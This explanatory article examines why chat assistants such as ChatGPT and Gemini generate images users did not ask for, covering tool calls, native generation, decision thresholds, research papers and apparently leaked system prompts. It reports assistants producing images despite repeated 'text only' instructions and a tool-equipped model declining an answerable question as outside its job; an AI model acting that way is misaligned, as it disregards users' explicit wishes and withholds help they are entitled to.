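# Unrequested image generation by chat assistants

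## What is an unrequested image, and how can a chat assistant produce one?

A chat assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answers typed messages in ordinary language. A user might ask one why bread dough has to rest before baking and get back a picture of dough under a cloth, with the line "Here is your resting dough!" beneath it. The user wanted a few sentences about yeast and gluten, and has to ask again.

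This exchange is invented but plausible. ChatGPT and Gemini can both write text and make images in one conversation, and the user does not always control which they get. An unrequested image is a newly generated image that the user neither explicitly asked for nor clearly implied wanting. Some are mistakes, like the dough image, while others are additions that a developer hopes the user will like.

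### Explicit and implied requests

In an explicit request, the user says they want an image, with or without a verb such as "draw". For example, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, the post that introduced image generation in its assistant, includes a sample user who is writing a school report on cirrus clouds and mentions needing photorealistic images of how wispy the clouds are. This is an explicit request, even if it reads like a remark about homework.

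An implied request is a wish for an image that the user never states but a reader can infer from context. For example, a user who has asked for pictures of a knight and a wizard for a card game might then type "now the dragon". The message would be unclear on its own, but after the first two pictures a reader can infer that the user wants a picture of the dragon.

A definition that looked only at the words would count the dragon as an error, and at least one large developer does not want its models to read people that way. On October 29, 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document in which it sets out how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company now puts faithfulness to human intent first, which means grasping what people want as well as what they literally typed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene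 su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) gives an example from the new text: a model that helps someone compare job offers may rely on a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, provided it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. (OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.)

Inference needs a limit, however, so the definition includes the word "clearly". Almost any subject can be illustrated, so if a picturable topic were enough to imply a request, almost no image would count as unrequested. A workable check is whether a person reading the conversation up to the reply would expect a picture next.

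The dough question clearly fails that check, but it would pass if it were reworded slightly to "What does properly rested dough look like?" The new wording still doesn't mention an image, but a picture answers it better than a paragraph does. A photograph of real dough would help a baker more than a generated picture, though.

If a parent asks for a bedtime story and the assistant adds an illustration, the illustration is unrequested unless something earlier pointed to it, such as a remark that the text is for a picture book. This case is harder to classify because many children's stories have pictures, but a story is complete without one. Whether an image is unrequested depends on what the user asked for or implied, so the term applies even if the parent is delighted with the illustration or the developer intended the assistant to add it. Some developers have the assistant add images, charts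 or diagrams when it judges that they will help. Such an addition is a proactive visual, and it is also an unrequested image if it is a newly generated image that the user neither asked for nor implied wanting.

An image is clearly unrequested if it appears in the reply right after a user writes "text only". The case is less clear ten messages later, when the same user writes "describe the ship". Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a later message replaces an earlier one of the same rank if it contradicts it, and when it is unclear whether the subject has changed, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. By that rule, "text only" still applies when the user writes "describe the ship", and would stop applying only if the user lifted it with a request such as "draw me the ship".

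The definitions are hardest to apply when a user uploads a photo without any message. The user may want a description, a translation of a street sign, or a blemish removed. If the assistant guesses and sends back a retouched copy, that copy is unrequested. But if the user has just sent three product photos, asking each time for a white background, and then sends a fourth without a message, a copy with a white background would count as requested. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the default setting of its image tool lets the model choose between generating a new image and editing one already in the conversation. That setting doesn't determine whether the user wants an image at all, but the assistant could ask.

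### Generated images, web images and charts drawn with code

Three kinds of image can look alike in a chat window. A model creates a generated image from scratch, usually from a description, and the scene it shows may never have existed. An image fetched from the web was published before the conversation, and the reader can in principle trace it to a page. For a chart or diagram drawn with code, the language model writes a short program, which a computer runs to place each bar or line according to numbers the reader can check. Generated images are the main subject here, and the other two are included for comparison.

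How an assistant produces an image affects what can be wrong with it. A web search can return a photo of the wrong bridge, but the bridge in it is real. A chart drawn with code can use bad data, but anyone who has the data can find the error. A generated image can show a bridge with an arch that doesn't exist, and nothing in the picture shows that the arch is invented.

The kinds of image are not always easy to tell apart. Image generators have become good at infographics, so a bar chart in a reply may be a generated image whose bars no program drew to scale. Generators can now also look things up. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's risks and tests, describes a thinking mode that uses live web search when making an image. Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Google has connected its newest image model to web and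 image search so that it can depict real monuments and products accurately. In both cases, the result is still a newly generated image.

Developers mark generated images, mostly in ways viewers cannot see. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists C2PA metadata (a standard record of a file's origin) and an invisible watermark. Google also puts a small Gemini logo in the corner. According to Clubic, users have been able to remove the logo since August 2026, except in the European Union and South Korea.

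### Tool calls and native generation

A chat assistant is built around a language model, which reads the conversation so far and produces the reply in small pieces called tokens. The assistant can produce an image in two ways.

One way a chat assistant can produce an image is through a tool call, a structured message that the language model writes to have another program do something. The application first gives the model a list of available tools and instructions for using them. To get an image, the model writes a message to the image generator describing the picture. The generator makes the image, and the application adds it to the conversation. The model then continues its response, and the user sees a single reply.

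According to OpenAI's documentation, when a developer includes the image tool, the chat model decides when to use it unless the developer sets an option that forces a call. The chat model also rewrites the user's prompt before it reaches the image generator. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, and the rewritten prompt adds that both animals are cute and friendly and that the style is warm. The chat model can therefore add details to a picture as well as start one. If a tool call produced the image of resting dough, the generator correctly drew what the prompt described, and the mistake was sending it that prompt.

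The other way is native image generation, in which the model that writes the text also produces the image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as embedded deep in the architecture of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It calls 4o image generation an autoregressive model and the older generator DALL·E a diffusion model. According to VentureBeat, a diffusion model learns to reconstruct images from text prompts by removing noise. An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, which is also how a language model writes a sentence. GPT-4o may combine the two methods. The best guess at the time, according to the newsletter Interconnects, was that GPT-4o makes a first pass autoregressively and a diffusion model then finishes the picture.

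One current Google model makes images itself. Its page, *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, lists text and images as both inputs and outputs. The page also lists function calling, Google's term for tool calls, as unsupported, so the model has no separate image generator to call. A model of this kind can also mix text and images in a single reply, which is called interleaved output.

A developer can log or block a tool call because it is a separate event, which appears in the model's output in OpenAI's interface as an item with its own type. Native generation doesn't separate the decision to make an image from the drawing of it. However, using separate models also causes problems. Interconnects argues that a single model is far easier to steer, and that having a chat model rewrite prompts for a separate image generator made some faults hard to trace, such as elephants appearing in pictures after a user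 had asked for none.

OpenAI's published descriptions suggest that ChatGPT now generates images through a tool call, so the term "native" is not a reliable guide to how it works. OpenAI's 2.5 system card describes policy checks that run before a request goes to "the image generation model", and the developer documentation describes a chat model passing work to a separate family of GPT Image models. OpenAI counts GPT-4o image generation, which was native, as version 1.0 of that family.

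### Who writes the model's input

The model's input usually contains text before the user types anything. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer puts before the conversation, and the user normally does not see it. It can set a tone, rule out subjects, list the tools and give rules for using them.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec sorts the model's input by source. System messages come from OpenAI. Developer messages come from whoever built the application, which may also be OpenAI. User messages contain what the person types and sometimes other data the application passes along. Assistant messages are the model's own earlier replies, and tool messages contain whatever a program sent back. People loosely call the system and developer messages together the system prompt. When instructions conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages.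 According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, which compares the two versions, the 2026 revision left this ranking essentially unchanged.

An image is unrequested if the user didn't ask for it, even if the company running the app did. Suppose a company that runs a homework app writes "illustrate every answer" in its developer message. A pupil asks how photosynthesis works and gets a painting of a leaf. The pupil can't see the instruction and will reasonably conclude that the assistant misread the question, when it was following the company's instruction. The company would have to edit that instruction to stop such images, because a better reading of the pupil's question would change nothing.

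### From DALL·E 3 to the image models of late 2026

A standalone image generator can hardly make an unrequested image, because everything a user types into it is a request for one. The problem requires a conversation in which the assistant normally replies with text but can also produce an image. Such conversations became possible in ChatGPT when OpenAI released DALL·E 3 to Plus and Enterprise subscribers, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI integrates its latest image generator DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT app* (2023) dates to October 19, 2023. OpenAI's *About DALL·E 3* explains that the user supplied an idea and ChatGPT wrote the detailed prompt for DALL·E 3.

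OpenAI announced GPT-4o with image output in May 2024 but didn't release that feature until more than ten months later. TechRadar's *OpenAI unveiled image generation for 4o* (2025) reports that Google added native image generation to Gemini in AI Studio, its developer platform, shortly before OpenAI's launch. On March 25, 2025, OpenAI made its native generator the default in ChatGPT for free and paying users and moved DALL·E to a separate part of the product (*Introducing 4o Image Generation*, 2025). An image often took up to a minute to generate. During the gradual rollout, some users still got DALL·E images, and Willison, in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, complained that nothing on the screen showed which method had made an image. OpenAI then added a note to the DALL·E images.

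OpenAI has released new versions quickly since then. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (OpenAI, 2025) introduced GPT Image 1.5 on December 16, 2025, with generation up to four times faster. ChatGPT Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. OpenAI released the current version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, on September 8, 2026 to all ChatGPT users, and to developers as two models, GPT-Image-2.5 Flare for speed and GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst for precision. *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer models produce more than 3 billion images a week, but it does not separate requested images from unrequested ones. If one in a thousand were unrequested, that would be more than three million a week.

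Google calls its line of image models Nano Banana, and Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* describes them as built on Gemini. The first, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, appeared in late August 2025 and brought more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. Nano Banana Pro followed in November. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) announced the second generation, formally Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on February 26, 2026. Google has since replaced it in the Gemini app with Nano Banana 2.1, and on November 16, 2026 began moving its image-editing product, Google Pics, to the same model, according to *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026).

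## How does an assistant decide between text and an image?

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. An assistant "decides" to draw when the model produces tokens that start an image, either by addressing a message to an image generator or by beginning the image itself. Otherwise, the user gets text. The model can produce these tokens without estimating what the user wants.

### One turn with an image tool

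Suppose a sailing app's assistant can generate images, and a user asks it how to tie a bowline, a knot that makes a fixed loop. Written steps would answer the question. A diagram might answer it better, but the user didn't mention one.

The app first assembles the model's input, including the list of tools and the instructions for using them. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the definitions of tools that developers build themselves go into the system message and count as billed input. The model therefore receives a tool's description on every turn for which the developer loads that tool, even if the user only asks when high tide is. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, because models choose more accurately from a small number.

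The model then starts its message. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, an assistant message can have a recipient as well as content, and if the recipient is a tool, the application passes the message to that tool. The application always sets the message's role, but the model normally writes the recipient. It therefore chooses between text and an image by whether it names an image-generation tool as the recipient, which is how it "can decide when and how to generate images", as OpenAI's current documentation puts it.

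OpenAI's guide to the harmony response format, which its gpt-oss language models use, shows such a choice token by token. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model first writes, in a channel meant for reasoning, that it needs the weather function. It then begins a new message, puts the function's name in the header and the city in the body, and ends with a marker that signals a call. Generation stops there so that the application can run the function. If the model had answered the user directly, it would have ended with the marker for a finished reply.

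The order is important, because the header comes before the body. If an image tool worked the same way, the model would address its message to the generator before writing a word about the picture. Any sensible second thoughts would have to come earlier, in the reasoning note. (The gpt-oss models don't make images themselves, and ChatGPT may use a different format internally, although OpenAI designed harmony to resemble the interface it offers to developers.)

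If a user asks how to tie a bowline, the model might send an image generator a prompt for a four-panel diagram of a rope with numbered steps. The app then receives a record of the call that contains the finished image and the prompt used to make it. OpenAI also lets developers show up to three partial versions during generation, so a user may see an unwanted diagram before it is finished.

The tool's response becomes a new message in the conversation, and the model runs again. It can then write text, call the image generator again or call another tool. Each assistant message has a true-or-false value called end_turn, and the cycle repeats until the model sets it to true, which returns control to the user. The model can therefore choose between text and an image several times in one turn. It may choose well at first, by writing out the steps, and still add a diagram afterwards.

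OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, documents a similar sequence for its own image tool. The model decides whether the request needs an image, writes the prompt, receives the image's URL and includes the image in its reply. If generation fails, for example because of a content policy, the model receives an error message instead. In the output, the image is a separate item that comes before the model's text, so an app that displays every item will show the image regardless of what the model then writes about it.

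The user takes no part in any of these steps. OpenAI's Model Spec does call for extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. An unwanted diagram does no such damage, so the rule does little to prevent unrequested images.

### Models that start an image as they write

Before ChatGPT existed, *Multimodal Dialogue Response Generation* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Divter, a system that could continue a conversation with text, a picture or both. Its first component produced only text, but it could include a special token to mark the words that followed as a description of an image. A second component turned that description into a picture. This resembles a tool call, except that the researchers trained the two components together in the final stage.

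Divter learned when to send a picture from PhotoChat, a collection of 12,286 conversations in which someone shares a photo. The researchers tested whether it could predict, from the conversation so far, that an image should come next. It scored 56.2 out of 100 on F1, which falls when a system predicts images that never came or misses images that did. T5-3B, a larger language model, had scored 58.9 in earlier work. The task is hard to do perfectly because a person who shares a photo could often have shared it a message earlier, or not at all.

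The first component was pretrained on ordinary text conversations before it was trained on PhotoChat. When Sun and colleagues skipped that pretraining, the F1 score fell to 47.3. When they instead skipped the image-generating component's pretraining, the score barely changed, falling to 55.9. Divter's ability to decide when to send an image seems to have come from pretraining on conversations, with almost no contribution from pretraining on image generation.

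This sense of when to send a picture also suited a particular kind of conversation, in which people share photos because, for example, the other person has never seen the place, or to express how they feel about an event. Human judges preferred Divter to DialoGPT, a text-only system, in 53.5% of comparisons and preferred DialoGPT in 27.4%, while a text-only version of Divter came out about even with DialoGPT. Pictures were welcome in these chats, but that is weak evidence that someone asking an assistant a question would want one.

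*Generating Images with Multimodal Language Models* (Koh, Fried and Salakhutdinov, 2023) describes GILL, a system that generates images without having the language model write a description first. GILL adds eight image tokens to the vocabulary of an existing language model, which it otherwise leaves unchanged. When the model produces the first of these tokens, the system adds the other seven automatically. A small network then converts the model's internal activity at those tokens into the kind of input that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, normally gets from its own text encoder.

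To teach the model when to produce the first image token, the researchers minimized this quantity:

−log p(first image token | s₁, …, sₜ)

Here s₁ to sₜ are the tokens of a caption, and the quantity is small when the model gives the image token a high probability after them. The training set held 3.3 million captioned images, and the researchers placed image tokens after every caption. The model therefore saw many examples of where an image belongs, but none of a user who wanted only text. Even so, Koh and colleagues observed that in dialogue-like text it usually produced an image only once or twice per conversation.

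GILL's image token determined whether the user got an image. A linear classifier then chose between generating a new image and retrieving an existing one from a collection. A retrieved photo suited the geyser Old Faithful, but a picture of a statue of an Egyptian god flying over Mars in aviator goggles had to be generated. To train the classifier, the researchers asked five people to compare a generated and a retrieved image for each of 1,632 prompts, and kept the roughly 900 prompts on which at least four of them agreed. The classifier's F1 score was 0.547 on a scale from 0 to 1, not far above random guessing at 0.451 and well below people at 0.851.

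Divter and GILL are now mainly of historical interest. Current research concentrates on unified models, which handle text and images in one network, and many of these don't choose between text and an image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* that existing unified models can produce both but typically generate only one type of output, which someone specifies in advance. Such a model would produce an unrequested image only if the person or software that sets the output type had chosen an image.

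ILLUME-X, a model built by Wang and colleagues, chooses between text and images as it generates a reply. It produces a begin-of-image token where an image should start and an end-of-sequence token when the whole reply is complete. These tokens fall under the same loss as ordinary words, so training penalizes starting an image in the wrong place in the same way as choosing the wrong word. The contents of the image fall under a different loss. During training, the researchers sometimes hide the preceding text or images so that they can adjust how strongly this context influences the images the model generates. They switch off the loss on words and special tokens for those examples, because the model could hardly learn where to place special tokens from a context with parts missing.

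ILLUME-X learns when to draw from its training examples. Some require a text answer about a picture, so the training includes cases where the right output has no image. The 100,000 new examples that Wang and colleagues assembled come from captioned video frames and from sequences that other AI models helped to write, illustrate or correct. These show where an image fits into a sequence, but not whether a particular user would have wanted it.

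Two other papers deal with images that are part of a longer process. *Think in Strokes, Not Pixels* (2026) describes a model that alternates between text and intermediate images until it has finished a picture. An extra loss term on the tokens that open and close an image trains it to switch between the two. The task is always to make a picture, so the model only has to learn when to switch. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) concerns models that draw to help themselves reason. On a geometry problem, such a model thinks, plans a drawing, draws it and examines the result before taking the next step. The user asked for a solution and may not want to see the sketch. If an app displayed it, it would be an unrequested image, though the model had a good reason to make it.

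A model can also decide between text and an image by planning its whole reply before writing it, as a unified model does in *UniWeaver* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The plan divides the request into units, and for each one the model writes text for the reader, an image prompt and a checklist of what the image should show. An image that fails its checklist gets up to two more attempts. On the researchers' own test of 120 tasks, the method raised the BAGEL model's score from 27.7 to 58.9 without further training.

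However, every unit in a UniWeaver plan gets an image, so the model can choose how many pictures to make and what to put in them, but it can't choose to make none. Chen and colleagues selected tasks for which pictures are useful and counted a reply as invalid unless each piece of text had its own image. Their scores are good evidence that planning improves an illustrated answer, but they don't measure whether the answer needed illustrations.

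Google's *Nano Banana image generation* describes a reply from its commercial Gemini models as a list of parts, each of which is text or an image. Gemini may or may not use a token like ILLUME-X's to switch between them. Google's *Gemini image generation limitations* warns developers that an ambiguous prompt may produce text and no image, and that the model may also draw the text as an image when the user wanted words. Google recommends naming the output explicitly, for example by asking for "narrative text along with illustrations". OpenAI similarly recommends using words such as "draw" and "edit" with its image tool.

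### Weighing an unwanted image against a missing one

Any method of choosing between text and an image has to work without certainty about what the user wants. If the odds were known, a small calculation would give the best choice.

Let p be the probability that the user wants an image, given everything in the conversation. The assistant can make two kinds of error. A false trigger, making an image the user did not want, has loss a, and a missed request, making no image when the user wanted one, has loss b. A correct choice has zero loss.

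An image is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. A text reply is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is pb. Making the image is better when (1 − p)a < pb, which rearranges to:

p > a / (a + b)

Suppose the penalty is 1 for an unwanted image and 3 for a missing one. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 3), or 0.25. If the penalties are swapped, the threshold is 0.75. These numbers are only illustrations. Only the ratio between the penalties affects the threshold, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it.

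Suppose four in ten people who ask how to tie a bowline want a diagram, so p is 0.4. The assistant should draw one if leaving out a wanted diagram is sufficiently worse than sending an unwanted one, even though six in ten people would then get a diagram they don't want. Otherwise, it should write out the steps. Its estimate of what users want is equally accurate in both cases. Frequent false triggers can therefore occur because the assistant misjudges what people want, or because it judges this correctly but treats unwanted images as doing little harm.

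An instruction such as "text only" lowers p, because the user has ruled images out. It probably also raises a, since an unwanted image is more annoying when the user has asked for none.

The assistant can also ask. In the Model Spec, OpenAI recommends clarifying questions "as appropriate" to guard against misunderstanding a task. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 0.2 regardless of the answer, and the assistant then does what the user wants. With a = 1 and b = 3, asking is better than making an image when 1 − p > 0.2 and better than replying in text when 3p > 0.2, so it is the best option when p is between about 0.07 and 0.8.

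| Probability that the user wants an image | Expected cost of an image | Expected cost of text | Cost of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Text |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.20 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 0.20 | Image |

That range is very wide, but many messages fall outside it, such as a request to fix a comma, where hardly anyone wants a picture, or "draw me a ship", where nearly everyone does. The range also shrinks quickly as the penalty for asking rises, as it will for a user who has already answered two questions. At a penalty of 0.6, asking is best only when p is between 0.2 and 0.4. At 0.75 or above, asking never beats the better of the other two choices.

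For the bowline, the assistant can inconvenience the user less by writing out the steps and offering a diagram at the end. The user then has to read one extra sentence if they wanted text, or send one more message if they wanted a diagram.

Deployed models learn a threshold of this kind implicitly, if they learn one at all. OpenAI's description of a tool call doesn't require a value for p, a or b. The model writes the image tool's name as the recipient because training has made that name likely in that context. If the training examples and feedback reflected what users want and how much they mind each kind of error, the model may behave roughly as if it had a sensible threshold. GILL's classifier did have an adjustable cutoff, and its F1 score ranged from 0.393 to 0.552 depending on the setting, but the cutoff was only used to choose between generating an image and retrieving one.

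Even a model that estimated p perfectly could apply the wrong threshold. Suppose it gives the token that starts an image a probability of exactly p. If it always picks the more likely option, it generates an image whenever p is above 0.5, which is the right rule only if an unwanted image is as bad as a missing one. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, a question with p = 0.1 gets an image one time in ten, so the same question can get text one time and an image another. Further training on human feedback could correct for this if the people giving the feedback penalize unwanted and missing images in the right proportion.

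## Why does an assistant make an image when the user wanted text?

Unclear messages can't explain all the unwanted images that people complain about. An assistant that has to guess what a user wants will sometimes guess wrong, but many of these images follow a plain question or appear after the user has explicitly ruled images out.

### What users report

In a 2024 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Image generated without a prompt*, a user describes asking a business question of a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up with someone's own instructions. The assistant answered, but when the user returned five minutes later, the conversation also contained an image. A note described it as the surreal landscape "you requested", with a river of musical notes and a cat playing a piano on a wooden bridge. The user had not requested it and, because the assistant was for a healthcare service, worried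 about what patients might get. Another user in the thread had asked for a summary of some OpenAI blog posts and also got an image.

Later reports mostly concern Gemini. One user complained that it constantly mistook questions for image requests. The user asked why a picture had come out wrong, hoping to write a better prompt, but Gemini kept rendering the same wrong picture until the user typed "RESPOND IN TEXT ONLY". In *Gemini as a research subject*, a student in Brazil describes using Gemini as an art director for a graduation project. The student wanted only written feedback on illustrations they had drawn, but Gemini made images even after the student had told it not to two or three times. *Issue with unwanted image generation triggering (Nano Banana) during prompt engineering* reports that Gemini generated images during a discussion of visual details, even though the user had told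 it to generate nothing before a specific command.

These reports show that unrequested images occur in both companies' products, sometimes against a clear instruction. They don't show how often this happens, because people rarely post about an assistant that answered in text. Readers can also rarely establish the cause from them. When another member of OpenAI's forum asked to see the business conversation, the user couldn't share it, because ChatGPT didn't yet support sharing conversations that contained images. The student had the same problem with Gemini.

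Without the conversation, even the basic facts are uncertain. The musical landscape had so little to do with business that the model may have responded to a request that nobody made, or a fault in the application may have shown the user a picture from another conversation. The model chose to make an image only in the first case. The user who posted *ChatGPT repeats itself verbatim over an over irrespective of what is asked* complains of ChatGPT "pushing images to me all the time", but doesn't say whether ChatGPT generated them or found them on the web.

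Five causes are plausible, and the evidence for them varies. A cause is "documented" if a company has acknowledged it or a published text shows it directly. It is "supported by experiment" if researchers have measured the effect in the same or a similar system. It is "inferred" if it would explain the reports but lacks direct evidence.

### Broad trigger rules in system prompts

A loosely worded rule in a system prompt on when to make an image will also cover messages from people who wanted text. Users have published several texts that appear to be system prompts from ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI and Google have not confirmed them, and some are more credible than others.

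The best-supported explanation is a DALL-E 3 system prompt from October 2023. *Now add a walrus* (Willison, 2023) quotes its main rule, under which ChatGPT should use the image generator "Whenever a description of an image is given". Willison made his own copy of the prompt. He thinks a model is very unlikely to invent such a text, because he had yet to see a published prompt turn out to be wrong. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports that the text was the same for different accounts.

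The rule seems to have lasted well over a year. *System Prompt of ChatGPT* reproduces versions from February and October 2024, and *Exploring the Dalle Tool Guidelines Provided by ChatGPT* (2024) has one from July. All three contain the same trigger and the instruction "DO NOT ask for permission to generate the image, just do it!"

This rule applies regardless of what the user wants. If someone pastes in a paragraph about a ruined castle and asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar, they have given a description of an image, so the rule, read literally, requires ChatGPT to draw the castle. The ban on asking permission makes this worse, because a quick question is often the best choice when the model is unsure. However, the rule doesn't explain the musical landscape, since a business question doesn't normally describe an image.

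The October 2024 version has much more cautious instructions for canvas, a ChatGPT feature that opens a document beside the conversation. The model should lean towards not opening a document when unsure, because doing so can surprise users. The prompt also lists cases where a document is inappropriate, such as explanations and answers to questions. An unexpected picture is surprising too, but the image rule has no such list. If the text is genuine, its writers apparently gave more thought to unwanted documents than to unwanted pictures.

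The Tech Oracle's *Leaked System Prompt of ChatGPT 4.5* reproduces a text from Reddit, dated March 7, 2025. The text has a new line near the top: "NEVER use the dalle tool unless the user specifically requests" an image. This looks like a correction for false triggers, but that is a guess. The old rule about descriptions still appears further down. The two rules conflict in the ruined castle example, and a model that gave more weight to the old one could still draw the castle.

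A GPT-4o prompt dated May 6, 2025 is less well sourced, because the copy, *openai-chatgpt4o-20250506*, is on a mirror of the code-sharing site GitHub. Under this prompt, the model should use the image tool when the user requests an image or wants specific changes to an attached one. It should then generate the image "without reconfirmation or clarification", unless the picture would include the user. This instruction applies only once the user has requested an image, but it removes a chance to catch a misread request. If the model offers a diagram or photo and the user accepts, the model should normally search for one instead of generating it.

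The fourth text is supposedly the prompt of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and even the person who published it, in *Did Gemini 2.5 accidentally leak its prompt to me?* (2025), doubts whether it is real. Besides direct requests and edits, it has a category called "Proactive Illustration". In stories, explanations and step-by-step guides, the model should add images "at logical points where a visual would be helpful or immersive". If this is genuine, a model that illustrated a bedtime story unasked was following its developer's rule. (The text also refers to a separate image model that fills in the pictures, whereas Google describes at least one later model in this line as producing text and images itself. Either the text is unreliable or the app combined two models.)

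Taken literally, the four sets of rules lead to different replies to the same message:

| User's message | DALL-E 3, 2023–24 | GPT-4.5, March 2025 | GPT-4o, May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Draw a ruined castle" | Image | Image | Image | Image |
| "Fix the grammar in this description of a ruined castle" | Image | Text, if the new line prevails | Text | Text |
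| "Write a long story about a ruined castle" | Unclear | Text | Text | Text with images |
| "Now the dragon", after two requested pictures | Image | Unclear | Image | Image |

These are interpretations of the wording, and the models may have behaved differently. The last row shows a drawback of the strict GPT-4.5 rule, since a model that requires a specific request may miss an implied one.

The DALL-E 3 wording is well documented, though unofficially, and the other three texts are less certain. The claim that such wording causes unrequested images is an inference. Testing it would require running the same conversations with and without the rule.

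The software around a model can also trigger an unrequested image. *ImAgent* (2025) describes an image-making system in which a model picks its next action from a fixed list. If the model's answer isn't on the list, the software generates or edits an image by default. This is sensible when all users want images, but in a chat assistant the same default would produce an image whenever the model failed to pick a listed action.

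### Words that suit both text and images

"Create a character for my novel", "design a week of meals" and "illustrate your point" are all requests for text, but people use the same verbs to request pictures. A model that relies too much on the verb will sometimes respond to requests like these with an image.

The direct evidence for this is weak. Workalizer's *Mastering Gemini* summarizes a thread on Google's support forum about words such as "image", "picture" and "photo" setting off Gemini's image-editing tool during text conversations. Often the user got only an error message about being unable to edit images. This account is second-hand, and the trigger words it lists are nouns.

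Researchers have found stronger evidence with tools that don't make images. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models call the wrong tool when the details of a request fit its input fields. In one example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, and the only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games. The tool can't help, but it has fields for a game title and a region, and the request supplies both.

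The researchers built 5,050 cases of this kind and ran them on five fairly small models. When they paired requests with randomly chosen tools, the models made a wrong call at most 0.16% of the time. When the tool's fields fitted the request, the rate was 10.5% to 41.9%, depending on the model, and it reached 90.4% in one model as the researchers added more matching fields. Replacing one field with another that the request couldn't fill cut wrong calls by 58% in one model and 83% in another, so the fit itself caused many of the errors.

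An image generator's main input is a free-text description, and almost any message about something visible can fill it, such as "Create a character for my novel." But Liu and colleagues varied how well the details in a message fit a tool's input fields, and did not test ambiguous verbs like "create". They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the models that had it, and a model that reasons before acting may infer that the user wants a paragraph. Experiments therefore support this cause for other tools, but it is only inferred for image generators.

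With a native model, the ambiguity can come from the training data. *ChatUMM* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a research model that produces both text and images. To get enough training conversations, the researchers had a language model rewrite image captions as messages a user might send. One sample message begins "Please imagine a scene where" and describes a person on a bench by a lake. A novelist could send the same words to ask for prose, but in this training data the correct reply is a picture.

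### Earlier images in the conversation

After several pictures in a row, a model might treat the next message as another picture request even if it's a question. That could explain why the Gemini user who asked about a faulty picture got the same picture again. It's also plausible because earlier pictures are part of the model's input.

Some general evidence suggests that conversation history interferes with the current turn. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested models that take in images or sound as well as text, and found that questions they could readily answer in isolation became substantially harder in the middle of a conversation. Sometimes a model could recover the relevant history but still failed to apply it. Earlier images can also make later ones worse. *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (2026) compared a long text-only history with an equally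 long one containing 22 images. New images tended to be blurred after the text-only history, and had speckles and distorted structures after the one with images. However, this finding is about image quality, and history may not affect the choice to make an image in the same way.

The most relevant experiment suggests the opposite. For *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 500 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question needed a tool ("What is the current weather in Paris?") and the other was on the same subject but needed only general knowledge (which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather). They gave six language models the general-knowledge questions with the tool available, then repeated the test in conversations where the model had already used the tool to answer the paired question.

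Needless calls fell in all six models, from 76.0% to 53.0% of trials in Llama 3.3 70B and from 16.0% to 2.8% in Grok 4.1 Fast. This suggests that one tool call did not encourage another, though some of the drops were small and the researchers ran each question only once per condition.

A single, necessary weather lookup may help a model by showing what the tool is for. Ten pictures in a row might instead suggest that the whole conversation is about making pictures. The experiment didn't test long runs of calls or image generation, so the effect of earlier images on the decision to draw is an inference.

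Paturi and colleagues also found that having a tool available can change a model's answers even if the model doesn't call it. The six models together answered 98.2% of the general questions correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, but its share of correct answers fell from 99.4% to 23.4%. In one case, it correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but when given a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some models seem to treat a narrow tool as defining their whole job. A model with an image tool might similarly treat questions as picture requests, though this too is inferred.

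Starting a new conversation is a common remedy. In *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Image Generation) Experimental stopped generating images*, a forum member advises deleting a chat once the model starts malfunctioning, because whatever triggered the problem stays in the history. However, that thread was about the opposite problem, Gemini no longer generating images, and the next poster reported that the advice hadn't worked.

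### An uploaded picture read as a request to edit it

People upload pictures for many reasons besides editing. The GPT-4o and Gemini prompts both list changing an uploaded picture as one reason to make an image. The GPT-4o prompt requires that the user want "specific changes", which should exclude someone who asks only for an opinion.

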